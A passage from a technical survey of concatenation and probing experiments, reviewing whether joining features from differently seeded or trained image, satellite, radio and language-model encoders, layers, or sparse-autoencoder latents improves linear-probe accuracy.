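| CAT4 | 93.42 | 63.06 |
| CAT10 | 93.75 | 66.19 |

Four jointly trained networks beat CAT4 on CIFAR-100, including when the probe had only a tenth of the labelled examples (49.65% to 47.48%). This is puzzling because two jointly trained networks hardly improve on one, and without repeated runs we can't tell how much of the result is luck. Still, it shows that joint training doesn't always fail as it did on ImageNet. Whether a single run learns useful extra features seems to depend on the objective and the size of the model.

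Part of the gain on iNaturalist may come from giving the probe more features of almost any kind. In the supervised experiment, three of the four jointly trained networks were nearly useless for ImageNet on their own. The four together still beat a single ResNet-50 by 4.0 points on iNaturalist, which is 46% of CAT4's gain. The share is 17% on CIFAR-100 and 2% on CIFAR-10. The three weak networks may have learned something about species that did not help on ImageNet, or they may have acted much like the random layers that helped Alain and Bengio's probes. Probing four untrained networks, or one trained network with three untrained ones, would distinguish between these possibilities.

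Averaging could also explain the gain. If each network represents the same property with its own independent error, a probe on the joined features can estimate that property more accurately, even if no network represents a property that the others lack. The gain would satisfy Definition 1, but it would not mean that training had dropped different features in different runs.

Some of the results look like the effect of averaging. In one experiment, Zhang and Bottou used tissue images from five hospitals to study tumour recognition. They trained the networks and probes on images from three hospitals and tested them on images from another. Single networks averaged 66.6% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points between runs. CAT20 averaged 76.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A reduction in spread this large is typical of averaging over many unstable predictors, though averaging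 alone need not raise the mean by ten points. Because the probes never trained on the test hospital, this experiment also doesn't measure the gain in optimal loss for either distribution.

In the same experiment, a method called Bonsai reached 78.2% with two rounds of feature discovery. It reweights the training examples so that features from earlier rounds stop being useful, which forces the network to find others. If two rounds designed to differ can match or beat twenty seeds, changing the seed is an inefficient way to find new features.

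Fine-tuning gives similar evidence. When Zhang and Bottou joined ten ImageNet networks and fine-tuned them together on iNaturalist, accuracy was 64.39%, barely above the 64.19% of a single network. When they fine-tuned each network separately and then trained a joint classifier on the combined features, accuracy reached 69.07%, against 66.99% for a fine-tuned network four times as wide. Averaging the outputs of the separately fine-tuned networks did almost as well as the joint classifier, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the networks' errors cancelling out. With frozen features, averaging classifiers did better than training a joint one on some tasks and worse on others.

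### Repetitions with other networks

Yunis repeated the main comparison with smaller networks trained on 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet images. Ten joined ResNet-18s, with about 110 million parameters in total, reached 29.8% on CIFAR-100, while one network four times as wide, with 181 million parameters, reached 25.1%. Each figure is uncertain by about half a point. This is good independent support for the central result, again with fewer parameters in the joined networks. According to Yunis, Yang and colleagues found in 2025 that larger networks also do worse than joined ones when both receive the same amount of computation.

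A second experiment in the thesis shows that training with different random seeds leaves some features undiscovered. Yunis trained each new network with a penalty on its similarity to an earlier one, measured by CKA. Ten such networks reached 35.7% on CIFAR-100, 5.9 points more than ten networks with ordinary random seeds. Barring strong weight directions had worked on the digits and pictures, but here it gave only 30.4%. Two networks can use different weight directions for essentially the same feature, and by CKA the barred networks were about as similar to each other as networks with ordinary seeds.

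The result for language models is more limited. Yunis trained small transformers on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. Averaging the predictions of six models gave a lower loss there than using one model three times as wide, which took similar computation, although the six-model average did slightly worse on new stories. The experiment compared predictions rather than probes. The ensemble's loss of 7.68, in natural logarithms, is also equivalent to guessing among about 2,000 equally likely tokens, so the models predicted the Wikipedia text very poorly.

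None of the attempts to make the language models more diverse worked better than training them from different random seeds. The CKA penalty made their internal features less similar, but the task's gradients remained similar. Yunis concludes that the models had satisfied the penalty without changing their predictions much. A low CKA score therefore doesn't guarantee that two networks have learned different things.

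On the training task, a linear probe can be more accurate on one wide network than on many narrow networks combined. In *How Does Overparameterization Affect Features?*, Duzgun, Jelassi and Li (2024) combined narrow networks with different starting weights until they had at least as many parameters as one wide network. They tested two kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a small transformer on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The probe on the combined networks was less accurate than the probe on the wide network when the narrow networks had less than half the full width.

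They then predicted each representation from the other by ridge regression and kept the residuals. Adding the wide network's residuals to the narrow networks improved accuracy, especially for the narrowest networks. Adding the narrow networks' residuals to the wide network did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. For CIFAR-10, the wide network contained useful information that the narrow ones lacked, with no sign of the reverse. The narrow networks had features that the wide one could not reproduce linearly, but those features did not help predict the label.

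Adding more seeds may never fill such a gap, because joined networks contain only the features that at least one of them has learned. Duzgun and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial example. Five signals s₁ to s₅ are each +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of s₁ + s₂ + s₃s₄s₅. Learning s₁ alone gives 75% accuracy, but s₃, s₄ and s₅ help only once the network has learned all three. Narrow networks start with few units that respond to any of the signals, and weight decay suppresses the units for s₃, s₄ and s₅ before they become useful together. On new examples, 300 joined networks of width 100 reached about 74% accuracy, while one network of width 30,000 reached 100%.

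These findings fit the ImageNet results better than they first appear to. On the training task, the ResNet-50 that is four times as wide slightly outperforms CAT10. Joining representations from different seeds has a clear advantage on other tasks, which Duzgun and colleagues did not test.

Seeds matter much less when networks share a pre-trained starting point. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) trained adapters, small additions to a pre-trained network, to predict recordings of brain activity. Across 15 seeds, the changes to the weights were almost perpendicular (cosine 0.026), but the resulting changes to the predictions were highly correlated (0.934). The part of the predictions specific to each seed was essentially noise, with a correlation of −0.003 with the brain recordings. Ensembles of different seeds stopped improving at about 12 members, but adding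 a member with a different pre-trained network still helped.

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) finds a similar result with a measure based on predicting one network's visual concepts from another's. Two networks with the same pre-training, fine-tuned on bird photographs with different seeds, had a similarity of about 0.89, compared with about 0.80 for networks with different pre-training. The comparison is based on only a few pairs, but it is consistent with the adapter study's finding that the pre-trained features limit what a new seed can change.

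### Keeping redundant features with very large dropout

If training drops redundant features because nothing rewards them, a training method that rewards redundancy should help on new data. Zhang and Bottou tested this in *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout* (2024, revised 2025). They used dropout, which sets randomly chosen features to zero at each training step. They dropped about 90% of the features in the last internal layer and multiplied the rest by ten to preserve the average.

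A feature is strongly relevant if it helps when all the network's other features are present, and weakly relevant if it helps only alongside some subsets of them. Ordinary training keeps the strongly relevant features. Dropout makes the network predict from random subsets of its features, so weakly relevant features become useful too.

Dropout gives a network a strong incentive to spread weight over redundant features. Suppose n features each equal the label, which is +1 or −1, and the output layer gives each a weight of 1/n. With 90% dropout, the variance of the prediction is 9/n, so it falls from 9 with one feature to 0.09 with a hundred.

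Zhang and Bottou fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-50 on four collections of images, each divided into four parts that differ in style or origin, such as sketches and photographs. They trained on three parts and tested on the remaining one. Average accuracy across the collections was 72.0% with ordinary fine-tuning, 72.9% with an ensemble of snapshots from one run, 72.5% with an ensemble of several runs, and 74.0% with 90% dropout. The gain was smaller with a large vision transformer, from 70.5% to 71.4%. Combining dropout with an ensemble gave 74.6% for ResNet-50, so dropout in a single run provided most of the benefit.

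Fine-tuning with high dropout works only if the network already has the features. When Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet-50 from random weights, the best dropout rate was about zero, and rates above 50% reduced accuracy on both familiar and new data. High dropout also helped less after simpler pre-training, where average accuracy rose from 70.0% to 70.6%, than after pre-training with many kinds of image alteration, where it rose from 72.0% to 74.0%. They argue that fine-tuning can use features buried in a pre-trained network but does little to create new ones.

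This supports the feature-dropping mechanism only indirectly, because the experiments measure the accuracy of whole networks on new data, and dropout can also improve accuracy by acting as a penalty on large weights. A more direct test would be to join the features of a network fine-tuned with dropout to those of one fine-tuned without it, and measure the gain over each network's features alone.

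### Similar behaviour after different training histories

In the experiments so far, the seed made two runs differ from the start. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, gave the two networks in each pair identical starting weights but different early training. One network learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits with the same sequence of examples.

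In 16 of 20 pairs, the networks soon came within 0.2 percentage points of each other in accuracy, with both at 97% or more, but their representations remained different. Mutlu's score is 1 minus the average CKA of two layers, so identical geometry gives zero. The pairs with matched accuracy averaged 0.139. The difference persisted in a longer experiment with five pairs, where the score was 0.190 after 50,000 shared training steps. The difference also appeared when the two early tasks contained the same ten digits in different orientations.

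Mutlu then trained new linear probes on the frozen features from step 10,000. With 50 labelled examples per digit, the probes on the two members of a pair differed by 0.58 points on average, and the 95% interval excluded zero. With 500 examples, the difference was 0.09 points. Its 90% interval, from −0.04 to 0.22, was well within the 0.5-point margin Mutlu had chosen for practical equivalence.

Mutlu compared separate probes and did not join the features, so the result supports equal accuracy but not equivalence under Definition 3. At step 10,000, the two networks misclassified about 1.4% and 1.5% of the test images and disagreed on 2.7%. If these figures refer to the same images, the networks shared at most about an eighth of their mistakes, and a probe on the joined features might correct some of the mistakes they did not share. That probe would take very little computation because all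 the networks are small and already trained.

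## Results for networks trained by different methods or on different data

Changing the training method or the data usually changes what a network learns more than changing the random seed does. It also tends to change how good the network is. A second network may therefore help because it is different or because it is better, and the two are easy to confuse.

### Image models, from a new seed to a new data set

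Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared 82 image models with a base model, a ResNet-50 with 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet. They grouped the models by how much their training differed from the base model's: only a new seed, other settings such as weight decay (51 models), another architecture (17), another training objective (2) or another data set, often a much larger one (12). Their main comparisons used only models with accuracy between 74% and 78%.

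The table pairs the base model with five others. SimCLR learned to give similar features to altered versions of the same image and different features to different images. CLIP-S learned to match web images with their captions.

| Partner | Main difference from the base model | Accuracy alone (%) | Images that only one of the two gets right (%) | Accuracy of averaged outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
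| ResNet-50 | Seed | 76.20 | 8.50 | 77.31 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Architecture | 76.88 | 11.36 | 78.65 |
| SimCLR | Objective | 75.60 | 12.77 | 78.35 |
| ViT-S/16 | Architecture, more labelled images | 77.86 | 12.49 | 79.73 |
| CLIP-S | Architecture, objective and data | 75.67 | 16.87 | 80.42 |

The linear-probe experiments paired the base model with a second ResNet-50 trained from a new seed, EfficientNet-B0 and CLIP-S, with the total number of features capped as described earlier. Combining half of each network's features gave higher accuracy than using all the features of either network alone. The gain was smallest for the new seed and largest for CLIP-S. CLIP-S is slightly less accurate than the base model, so its own accuracy cannot explain the gain.

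They also ranked the features of each pair by a covariance score meant to favour variety, then added them in steps of 256 until a probe reached 76% accuracy. On average, pairs that differed only in their seed needed 2,304 features, pairs with different settings 2,057, pairs with different architectures 1,392, and pairs with different data sets 512. These counts are weaker evidence than the capped mixtures. A single ResNet-50 reaches 76.2% with 2,048 features, so the 2,304 partly reflects a poor ranking. A network whose information is concentrated in a few features would also lower the count, even if it added nothing the other network lacked.

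Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues conclude that the networks learn overlapping sets of features and that neither set contains the other. The second conclusion is partly due to the study's design. Networks with equal losses have equal concatenation gains, so if two networks are equally good, one cannot contain all the information in the other plus more. Only a comparison of networks of unequal strength could find such a case.

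### Equal accuracy can hide a stronger network

The study's most striking result came from averaging the base model's predictions with those of ALIGN, another network trained on images and captions. This gave 83.4% accuracy, although ALIGN alone had a zero-shot accuracy of 75.5%. Zero-shot means that ALIGN chose the class whose name best matched the image, without a classifier trained on ImageNet labels. A linear classifier on ALIGN's features reached 84.7% by itself, more than the two models' averaged predictions. Adding the base model to this classifier raised accuracy by only 0.8 points, to 85.5%.

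The same pattern holds for a large version of CLIP. Used zero-shot, it was 76.6% accurate alone and 83.2% accurate when averaged with the base model. A linear classifier on its features reached 85.0% alone and 85.4% with the base model. The zero-shot accuracy of these networks matched ResNet-50's accuracy, but their features were far better for a linear probe.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that low-accuracy models can improve high-accuracy ones. They raised a model's accuracy from 82.9% to 86.7% by combining it only with models whose accuracy was at most 77.4%. The best first addition was zero-shot ALIGN. This weakens the finding, because ALIGN was a weak predictor but had a stronger representation than the model it helped.

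The 75.7% for CLIP-S does not have this problem, because it comes from a linear classifier. CLIP-S did better than ResNet-50 on classes of human-made objects and worse on animals and plants, probably because the two networks learned from very different collections of images. Differently trained networks also complemented each other on Pascal VOC, where the task is to name the objects in a photograph. The best pair scored 91.4%, compared with 90.7% for the best single network.

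### Different objectives on the same satellite images

The concatenation experiments in *How to Embed Matters* (2026) use three small vision transformers trained on the same satellite images with different objectives. The MAE network learned to fill in hidden parts of an image, while the DINO and SoftCon networks learned to represent different views of a place similarly. Each network produces 384 features, and linear regressions on them predict eight quantities, including cloud cover, biomass and the share of land under crops.

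Joining the average of one network's patch vectors to the vector of its special summary token raised the average R² by less than about 0.03. Joining the average patch vectors of two networks raised it by 0.04 to 0.07. Both combinations have 768 features, so the number of features does not explain the difference.

Part of the larger gain arises because the networks are good at different tasks. DINO has an R² of 0.84 for crops and 0.33 for clouds, while MAE has 0.61 and 0.68. Using the better of the two for each task would raise the average from MAE's 0.54 to 0.58. For DINO and SoftCon, the same choice would add only about 0.01, so most of their gain must come from combining features for a single task. The improvement was clearest for clouds but also appeared for biomass and surface temperature.

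The exact sizes are uncertain because some of the probes performed poorly. The probe on DINO for variation in surface temperature had an R² of −0.13, which is worse than always predicting the mean, so it had either overfitted or stopped training too early.

A single better network could also do as well as a joined pair. TerraMind, a transformer of the same size trained on several kinds of satellite data, reached an average R² of 0.64 with 384 features. The joined pairs reached at most about 0.63, estimated from the separate scores and the reported gains.

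### Three encoders for radio signals

Mohamed and colleagues trained three encoders on about 25,000 radio recordings, one with MAE, one with SimCLR, and one with JEPA, which predicts the features of hidden regions instead of the raw signal. The table compares linear probes on 256 features from MAE, the best small encoder overall, with probes on larger encoders and on combinations of small ones.

| Task | MAE, 256 features | Best single encoder with 768 | All three joined, 768 | Without MAE, 512 | Without JEPA, 512 | Without SimCLR, 512 |
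|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of signal (%) | 85.9 | 86.2 | 88.3 | 85.7 | 88.6 | 86.3 |
| Position error (metres) | 2.28 | 1.76 | 1.68 | 2.13 | 1.90 | 1.86 |
| Choice of antenna beam (%) | 57.7 | 62.4 | 65.2 | 58.5 | 61.9 | 62.9 |
| Line of sight (%) | 93.5 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 93.1 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Type of jamming (%) | 95.6 | 96.1 | 96.7 | 92.7 | 97.0 | 95.6 |
| Type of interference (%) | 76.5 | 84.6 | 84.8 | 80.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |

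The three joined encoders did best on average in every comparison with single encoders of the same output size, using 19 million parameters rather than 57 million. Widening the small MAE encoder alone gives much of the same improvement. It accounts for 8.1 of the 8.3 points gained on interference and 0.52 of the 0.60 metres gained on position, but only 4.7 of the 7.5 points gained on antenna beams. On the last three tasks, the joined encoders lead the wide ones by at most 0.6 points, which is close to the variation between random splits of the data.

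Leaving out MAE reduces performance most on every task, while leaving out JEPA does not reduce it on three of them. The pairs in the table have newly trained probes, so they also check the reported leave-one-out test, which set an encoder's features to zero. Removing MAE in that test raised the position error by 26% and lowered beam accuracy by 10.5%, compared with 27% and 10% for the newly trained pair without MAE, so zeroing the features was not misleading here. On interference, leaving out any one encoder reduces performance by about 4 points, which suggests that the number of features matters more there than the objective.

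The residual test described earlier supports a real difference in content. For SimCLR, the residuals recovered nearly all of the gain on position, beams and interference, and about half of the gain on signal type. To show that the training objectives caused the difference, the experiment would also need three MAE encoders trained with different seeds.

A single network can learn much of the same information if each objective has its own part of the network. Mohamed and colleagues trained a network whose first two layers feed three two-layer branches, one for each objective. With as many layers in total as one small encoder, it reached 87.1% on the type of signal, a position error of 1.73 metres and 86.6% on interference. Each branch has to reduce its own loss, whereas Zhang and Bottou's jointly trained networks shared a single loss, and one of them contributed nearly all of the result.

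### Large pre-trained networks and few labels

Researchers using large pre-trained networks often have few labelled examples for a new task. In *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them*, Ramtoula, Lajoie and colleagues (2025) combined four vision transformers: the self-supervised DINOv2, two networks trained on images and captions (DFN CLIP and SigLIP), and SAM, which learned to outline objects. They tested them on 19 tasks with 1,000 labelled images each. Their probe was a small transformer with 1.7 million parameters that read all the layers, so the results apply to a more flexible family of probes than linear ones.

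DINOv2 alone had an average accuracy of 77.9%, compared with 78.2% for all four networks together and 78.6% for the two that seemed most relevant to each task. SAM alone averaged 63.8%, and leaving it out of the four raised accuracy on validation data from 76.2% to 76.9%. On a scene recognition task, SigLIP alone reached 53.1%, higher than the 50.4% for all four together.

The probe could have given SAM's features zero weight, so the drop comes from fitting a large probe to a thousand examples. An overall gain of 0.3 points is therefore weak evidence of how much the networks differ.

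Language models that process images with several encoders give similar results. *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders* (2025) masked different combinations of encoders. Cambrian-1 8B did 3.5% better with its best three encoders than with all of them, and Eagle-X5 7B lost less than 4% when three particular encoders were masked. Masking measures how well an existing model uses its encoders, and a new probe might use them better.

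### Stronger or different

Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest data for separating how strong an encoder is from how much it differs from another, in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*. They trained logistic regressions on frozen features from one or two encoders, using 11 data sets and 1 to 16 labelled images per class. For encoders trained with captions, the probe also received the encoder's representation of each class name as an extra training example. The table gives average accuracies with 16 images per class. CLIP, MetaCLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and PE-Core were trained on images and captions, and DINOv3, Web-SSL and MAE on images alone.

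| First encoder | Second encoder | First alone (%) | Second alone (%) | Joined (%) | Gain over the better one (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | DINOv3 | 80.6 | 86.2 | 87.1 | 0.9 |
| SigLIP | DINOv3 | 85.0 | 86.2 | 88.3 | 2.1 |
| SigLIP2 | DINOv3 | 86.2 | 86.2 | 88.6 | 2.4 |
| PE-Core | DINOv3 | 87.0 | 86.2 | 88.9 | 1.9 |
| PE-Core, large | DINOv3 | 90.8 | 86.2 | 91.4 | 0.6 |
| MetaCLIP | Web-SSL | 83.5 | 82.0 | 85.9 | 2.4 |
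| CLIP | SigLIP | 80.6 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 0.5 |
| SigLIP2 | PE-Core | 86.2 | 87.0 | 88.1 | 1.1 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 85.0 | 52.0 | 84.3 | −0.7 |

Adding DINOv3 to CLIP raises accuracy by 6.5 points, but DINOv3 alone is 5.6 points better than CLIP. Only the remaining 0.9 points are evidence that the two networks complement each other, and that gain may come partly from the class names, which the probe on DINOv3 alone did not receive.

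Bensaid and colleagues conclude that DINOv3 helps in proportion to what the other encoder lacks. Its contribution falls from 6.5 points with CLIP to 3.3, 2.4, 1.9 and finally 0.6 with the large PE-Core. The gain over the better network, however, is small when DINOv3 is much stronger, peaks at 2.4 points when the two are equal, and shrinks again when DINOv3 is much weaker. A pair's gain over its weaker network includes the difference in strength between the two, so only the gain over the stronger network measures what the weaker one adds.

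Among networks of similar strength, the gain from pairing depends on how the two were trained. Pairing an image-and-caption network with a self-supervised one gains about 2 points over the better network, while pairing two image-and-caption networks, SigLIP2 and PE-Core, gains 1.1. MetaCLIP and Web-SSL learned from the same images and still gain 2.4 points when paired, so the gain does not require different training images, though Web-SSL's larger size may contribute. Some of DINOv3's training images were found by searching for pictures similar to undisclosed data sets. Those images might resemble the test images, which could explain gains from pairing with DINOv3. Web-SSL was trained without such searches, and pairing it with MetaCLIP still produces a gain.

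The self-supervised features may contribute fine detail. When Bensaid and colleagues removed everything but fine detail from the images, DINOv3 kept 65% of its accuracy and CLIP kept 49%. Adding DINOv3 to SigLIP also helped most with distinguishing aircraft models, by an average of 12.3 points across the different numbers of labelled images.

The advantage of adding a second network may disappear when the data change. Bensaid and colleagues trained probes on ImageNet and tested them, without retraining, on four altered versions of it, including sketches. Adding DINOv3 raised average accuracy for PE-Core from 70.3% to 71.9%, but lowered it for the large PE-Core from 82.8% to 81.8%, even though it had made almost no difference on ImageNet.

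These experiments suggest that networks of similar strength trained with different objectives differ in usable information, and the differences are largest when the training data also differ. It is less clear how much of each gain would have come from simply adding a second seed of the same encoder, because none of the 2025 and 2026 experiments tested this. In the 2021 comparison, averaging the base model with a reseeded copy gained 1.1 points, about a quarter of the 4.2 points gained with CLIP-S.

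## Results for layers and sparse features of language models

The two representations in a concatenation test can also come from the same network. Researchers have used the test this way to find out what a layer of a language model adds to its input. A related question is whether sparse features computed from a layer add anything to that layer.

### Subtracting a baseline or conditioning on it

Subtracting a baseline's probe score from a layer's can hide what the layer adds. When a probe predicts parts of speech, a common baseline is the word's embedding, the vector that represents the word before the model takes context into account.

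A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose nine words in ten have only one possible part of speech, and a linear probe can identify it from the embedding. The other words have two equally likely parts of speech, so the average loss on the embedding is 0.1 bits. Suppose also that a layer encodes the part of speech only for the ambiguous words, and that a probe on the layer has a loss of 3 bits on each of the others. Its average loss is then 2.7 bits. Subtracting this from the embedding's loss gives the layer a score of −2.6 bits. But a probe on the layer and the embedding together has no loss, so the layer adds 0.1 bits, which is all the part-of-speech information missing from the embedding.

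Earlier studies of ELMo, a 2018 language model with an embedding layer and two layers that take in context, had found more grammatical information in layer 1 than in layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggested in 2019 that the difference might come from information already in the embedding. Hewitt and colleagues later used both calculations to settle whether it did.

The probes, linear maps followed by softmax, predicted five properties of English text. Four were properties of single words: coarse part of speech (17 categories), fine-grained part of speech, grammatical relation to the governing word, and whether the word belongs to a name. The fifth was whether a sentence expressed a positive or negative opinion, predicted from the average of the sentence's word vectors. The table gives the results in bits. Its last two columns are calculated from the others.

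| Property | Layer 1 minus embedding | Layer 2 minus embedding | Layer 1 adds to embedding | Layer 2 adds to embedding | Embedding adds to layer 1 | Embedding adds to layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Fine part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
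| Names | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

A difference between separate scores equals the difference between the two concatenation gains, so subtraction and conditioning together give both gains.

With subtraction, layer 1 leads layer 2 by 0.04 bits on coarse parts of speech, but with conditioning it leads by only 0.02. The other 0.02 bits came from information in the embedding that a linear probe could no longer fully read from layer 2. For grammatical relations, 0.13 of the 0.18-bit lead remains with conditioning, so Hewitt and Liang's suggestion explains only part of the difference between the layers.

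The smallest effects in the table are uncertain. The embedding appears to worsen the sentiment probe on layer 1 by 0.01 bits, which Proposition 1 rules out for optimal probes. Rounding may account for most of that difference, but several other entries are no larger. The table also doesn't show whether layer 1 contains all the information in layer 2, because that would require a probe on both layers together.

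In RoBERTa, a 2019 transformer with twelve layers above its embeddings, subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditioning showed that only the information already available in the embedding fades, and that the rest persists much deeper into the network. Conditioning also reduced the differences between layers for grammatical relations but left the trends for names and sentiment unchanged.

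A layer can show a positive gain in these experiments without using the context. A linear probe may be unable to recover every word's usual part of speech from its embedding. A layer can make that information easier to recover, and so produce a gain, just by recoding the embedding nonlinearly, without using information from any other word. Replacing the embedding with a separate feature for every word in the vocabulary would rule this out, since a linear probe could then learn the right probabilities for each word, though it would need far more data for rare words.

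### Baselines for larger language models

Studies of models newer and larger than ELMo and RoBERTa have mostly adopted only parts of the method. *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* (2024) compared the layers of LLaMA by V-information because accuracy did not distinguish them well, but it did not condition on a baseline. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) looked for the layer where a supplied passage adds the most information, given the question. It estimated this from how much the passage changed a probability distribution, an approximation that bounds V-information on only one side.

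Other studies still compare separate scores. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for the capabilities a user's query requires. On 220 queries with misleading wording, probes on the model's internal states were 79% accurate, compared with about 62% for three classifiers given only the text.

A lead over the baseline is good evidence that the model adds something. By Proposition 1, on data like the training data, the gain from adding the model's features is at least as large as their lead. But if the features score below the baseline, we can't tell from the comparison whether the model adds anything, as the invented example showed.

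Garg re-examined four well-known probing studies, one of which had found that Llama-2 represents the locations of named places. For places around the world, the spelling of the names alone predicted the coordinates with an R² of 0.61, and the published probes closed 63% to 77% of the gap between that and a perfect score. For places within New York City, spelling gave an R² of 0.33, while the published probes reached 0.22 on the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.36 on the 70-billion one. The New York scores leave open whether Llama-2 represents the city's geography, because a probe on the spelling and the activations together could still do better than a probe on either alone.

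Garg's second example concerns Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. A linear probe identified whether each square held a black disc, a white disc or no disc with 74% accuracy. A baseline that used who had placed each disc but ignored later flips reached 80%. When the label instead recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, the linear probe reached 99% and the baseline 81%, so the network clearly keeps track of flips. Computing a disc's colour from this label requires multiplying it by whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do.

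*How Much is Left?* (2026) trained linear probes on Qwen3-4B to predict how many tokens remained in its answer to a maths problem. The error of single-layer probes was high at the embedding, fell through the middle layers and levelled off at around 80 tokens. A probe that read all the layers did better than any single-layer probe, which suggests that even the best layer lacks some information that the others contain. In the earlier experiment on planted instructions, joining three adjacent layers slightly lowered the average score. Adjacent layers may be too similar to add much, but the two experiments also differed in their models, labels and training settings.

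### What sparse features could add

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, called latents, most of which are zero for any given token. Its encoder computes weighted sums of the activations and sets the small ones to zero. Its decoder then approximates the original activations with weighted sums of the latents. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to a concept people can recognise.

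The latents are computed from the activations, so they add no Shannon information to them, but they can still help an optimal linear probe. That help must come from the nonlinear step of setting values to zero, because the probe can compute the encoder's weighted sums itself.

For example, let an activation a be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the label record whether a is zero. The best linear probe on a does no better than guessing, and its loss is 0.92 bits. An encoder could have the two latents max(a, 0) and max(−a, 0). A linear probe on them can bring the loss as close to zero as we like, because their sum is zero only when a is zero.

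Real SAEs reconstruct the activations imperfectly, so the activations may also contain information that the latents lack. Even if adding the latents to the activations doesn't lower the optimal loss, it could help a probe with few training examples. If one latent matches the concept, the probe doesn't have to estimate a direction across thousands of activation dimensions.

### The test on 113 tasks

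In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs help someone who already has good ordinary probes. They collected 113 two-class tasks, such as picking out front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They used the activations for each text's last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from 2024. For the SAE probes, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the classes and trained a logistic regression on them. The ordinary probes used the raw activations and came in five kinds, including logistic regression, decision trees and small neural networks.

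For each task, the researchers chose the probe with the best AUROC on validation data, first from the ordinary probes alone and then from a set that also included SAE probes. The change in test AUROC measures the benefit of adding the SAE probes. With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also did not help on average with fewer examples or unequal classes. When some training labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data, validation scores were unreliable, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and found it no better on average. The results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B, though the researchers did not repeat the test with changed data on that model.

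This is strong evidence about the practical value of these SAE probes, but it is not a concatenation test. The procedure chooses between probes on separate features, so it cannot find a gain that requires both, as in the earlier example with the label a + b. Keeping at most 128 latents may also discard useful ones. However, SAEs are less likely to show an advantage here than in a linear test, because decision trees and neural networks can compute nonlinear features of their own.

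A direct test would train one linear probe on the activations and latents together, with a separate penalty for each. Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 activations per token, so the test would need many more than 1,024 examples. It would also need a control with the same number of random features passed through the same nonlinearity. Almost any nonlinear features might help a linear probe, so the SAE latents would have to help more than the random features to show that the SAE's training had found something useful.

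Some of the latents were narrower than the concepts they seemed to represent. One distinguished English sentences containing "living room" from others with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French.

In another task, recognising grammatical sentences, a single latent appeared to be more accurate than the labels. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample. On those sentences, the latent matched the vote much more often than logistic regression did. Scoring against the original labels would count these matches as errors. A concatenation gain can only show that features help to predict the labels provided, including any mistakes in them.

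Kantamneni and Engels also discussed the work in a post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*. One reader objected that even an ideal SAE might do worse in this comparison and still be valuable for discovering how a model works. Another objection was that using one layer for every task is unfair to SAEs, because a concept may correspond to a few latents at some other layer, while an ordinary probe can combine many weak signals at the chosen one. Someone replied that this was right in principle but would probably make little difference.

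### Gains from reading more tokens

SAE probes do better when they use the whole text. In Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, SAE probes on the last token beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks. Taking each latent's highest value over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, in a sample of 60 tasks, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the researchers added an ordinary probe that learned how much weight to give each token, the SAE probes beat the ordinary probes on only 8.7% of tasks.

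Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, found more favourable results with GPT-4o. They tested probes for harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Their SAE had about 512,000 latents. They took each latent's maximum over all tokens, then selected the most useful latents. Probes on these latents generally beat probes on the last token's activations, except on film reviews when training data were scarce. Taking the maximum of the raw activations over all tokens lowered performance.

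Probes did equally well on the maximum of the encoder's weighted sums before the SAE set small values to zero, so the benefit did not depend on that step. At a single token, these sums could not improve an optimal linear probe on the activations, but taking a maximum over tokens is nonlinear. The SAE seems to have helped by supplying good directions along which to take the maximum.

In a small concatenation test, Tillman and Mossing also trained a classifier on two numbers, the output of a probe and the model's own preference for answering "Yes" or "No" when asked about the text. The classifier did not do substantially better than the better of the two alone. However, reducing the activations to one number first could hide a gain, because a joint probe might need to weight the activations differently when it also has the model's answer.

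*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that the positive and negative results need not contradict each other. The studies differ in how they combine tokens, select latents, train classifiers and choose baselines, so pooling over tokens is only one possible explanation for their different results.

### What sparse autoencoders lose

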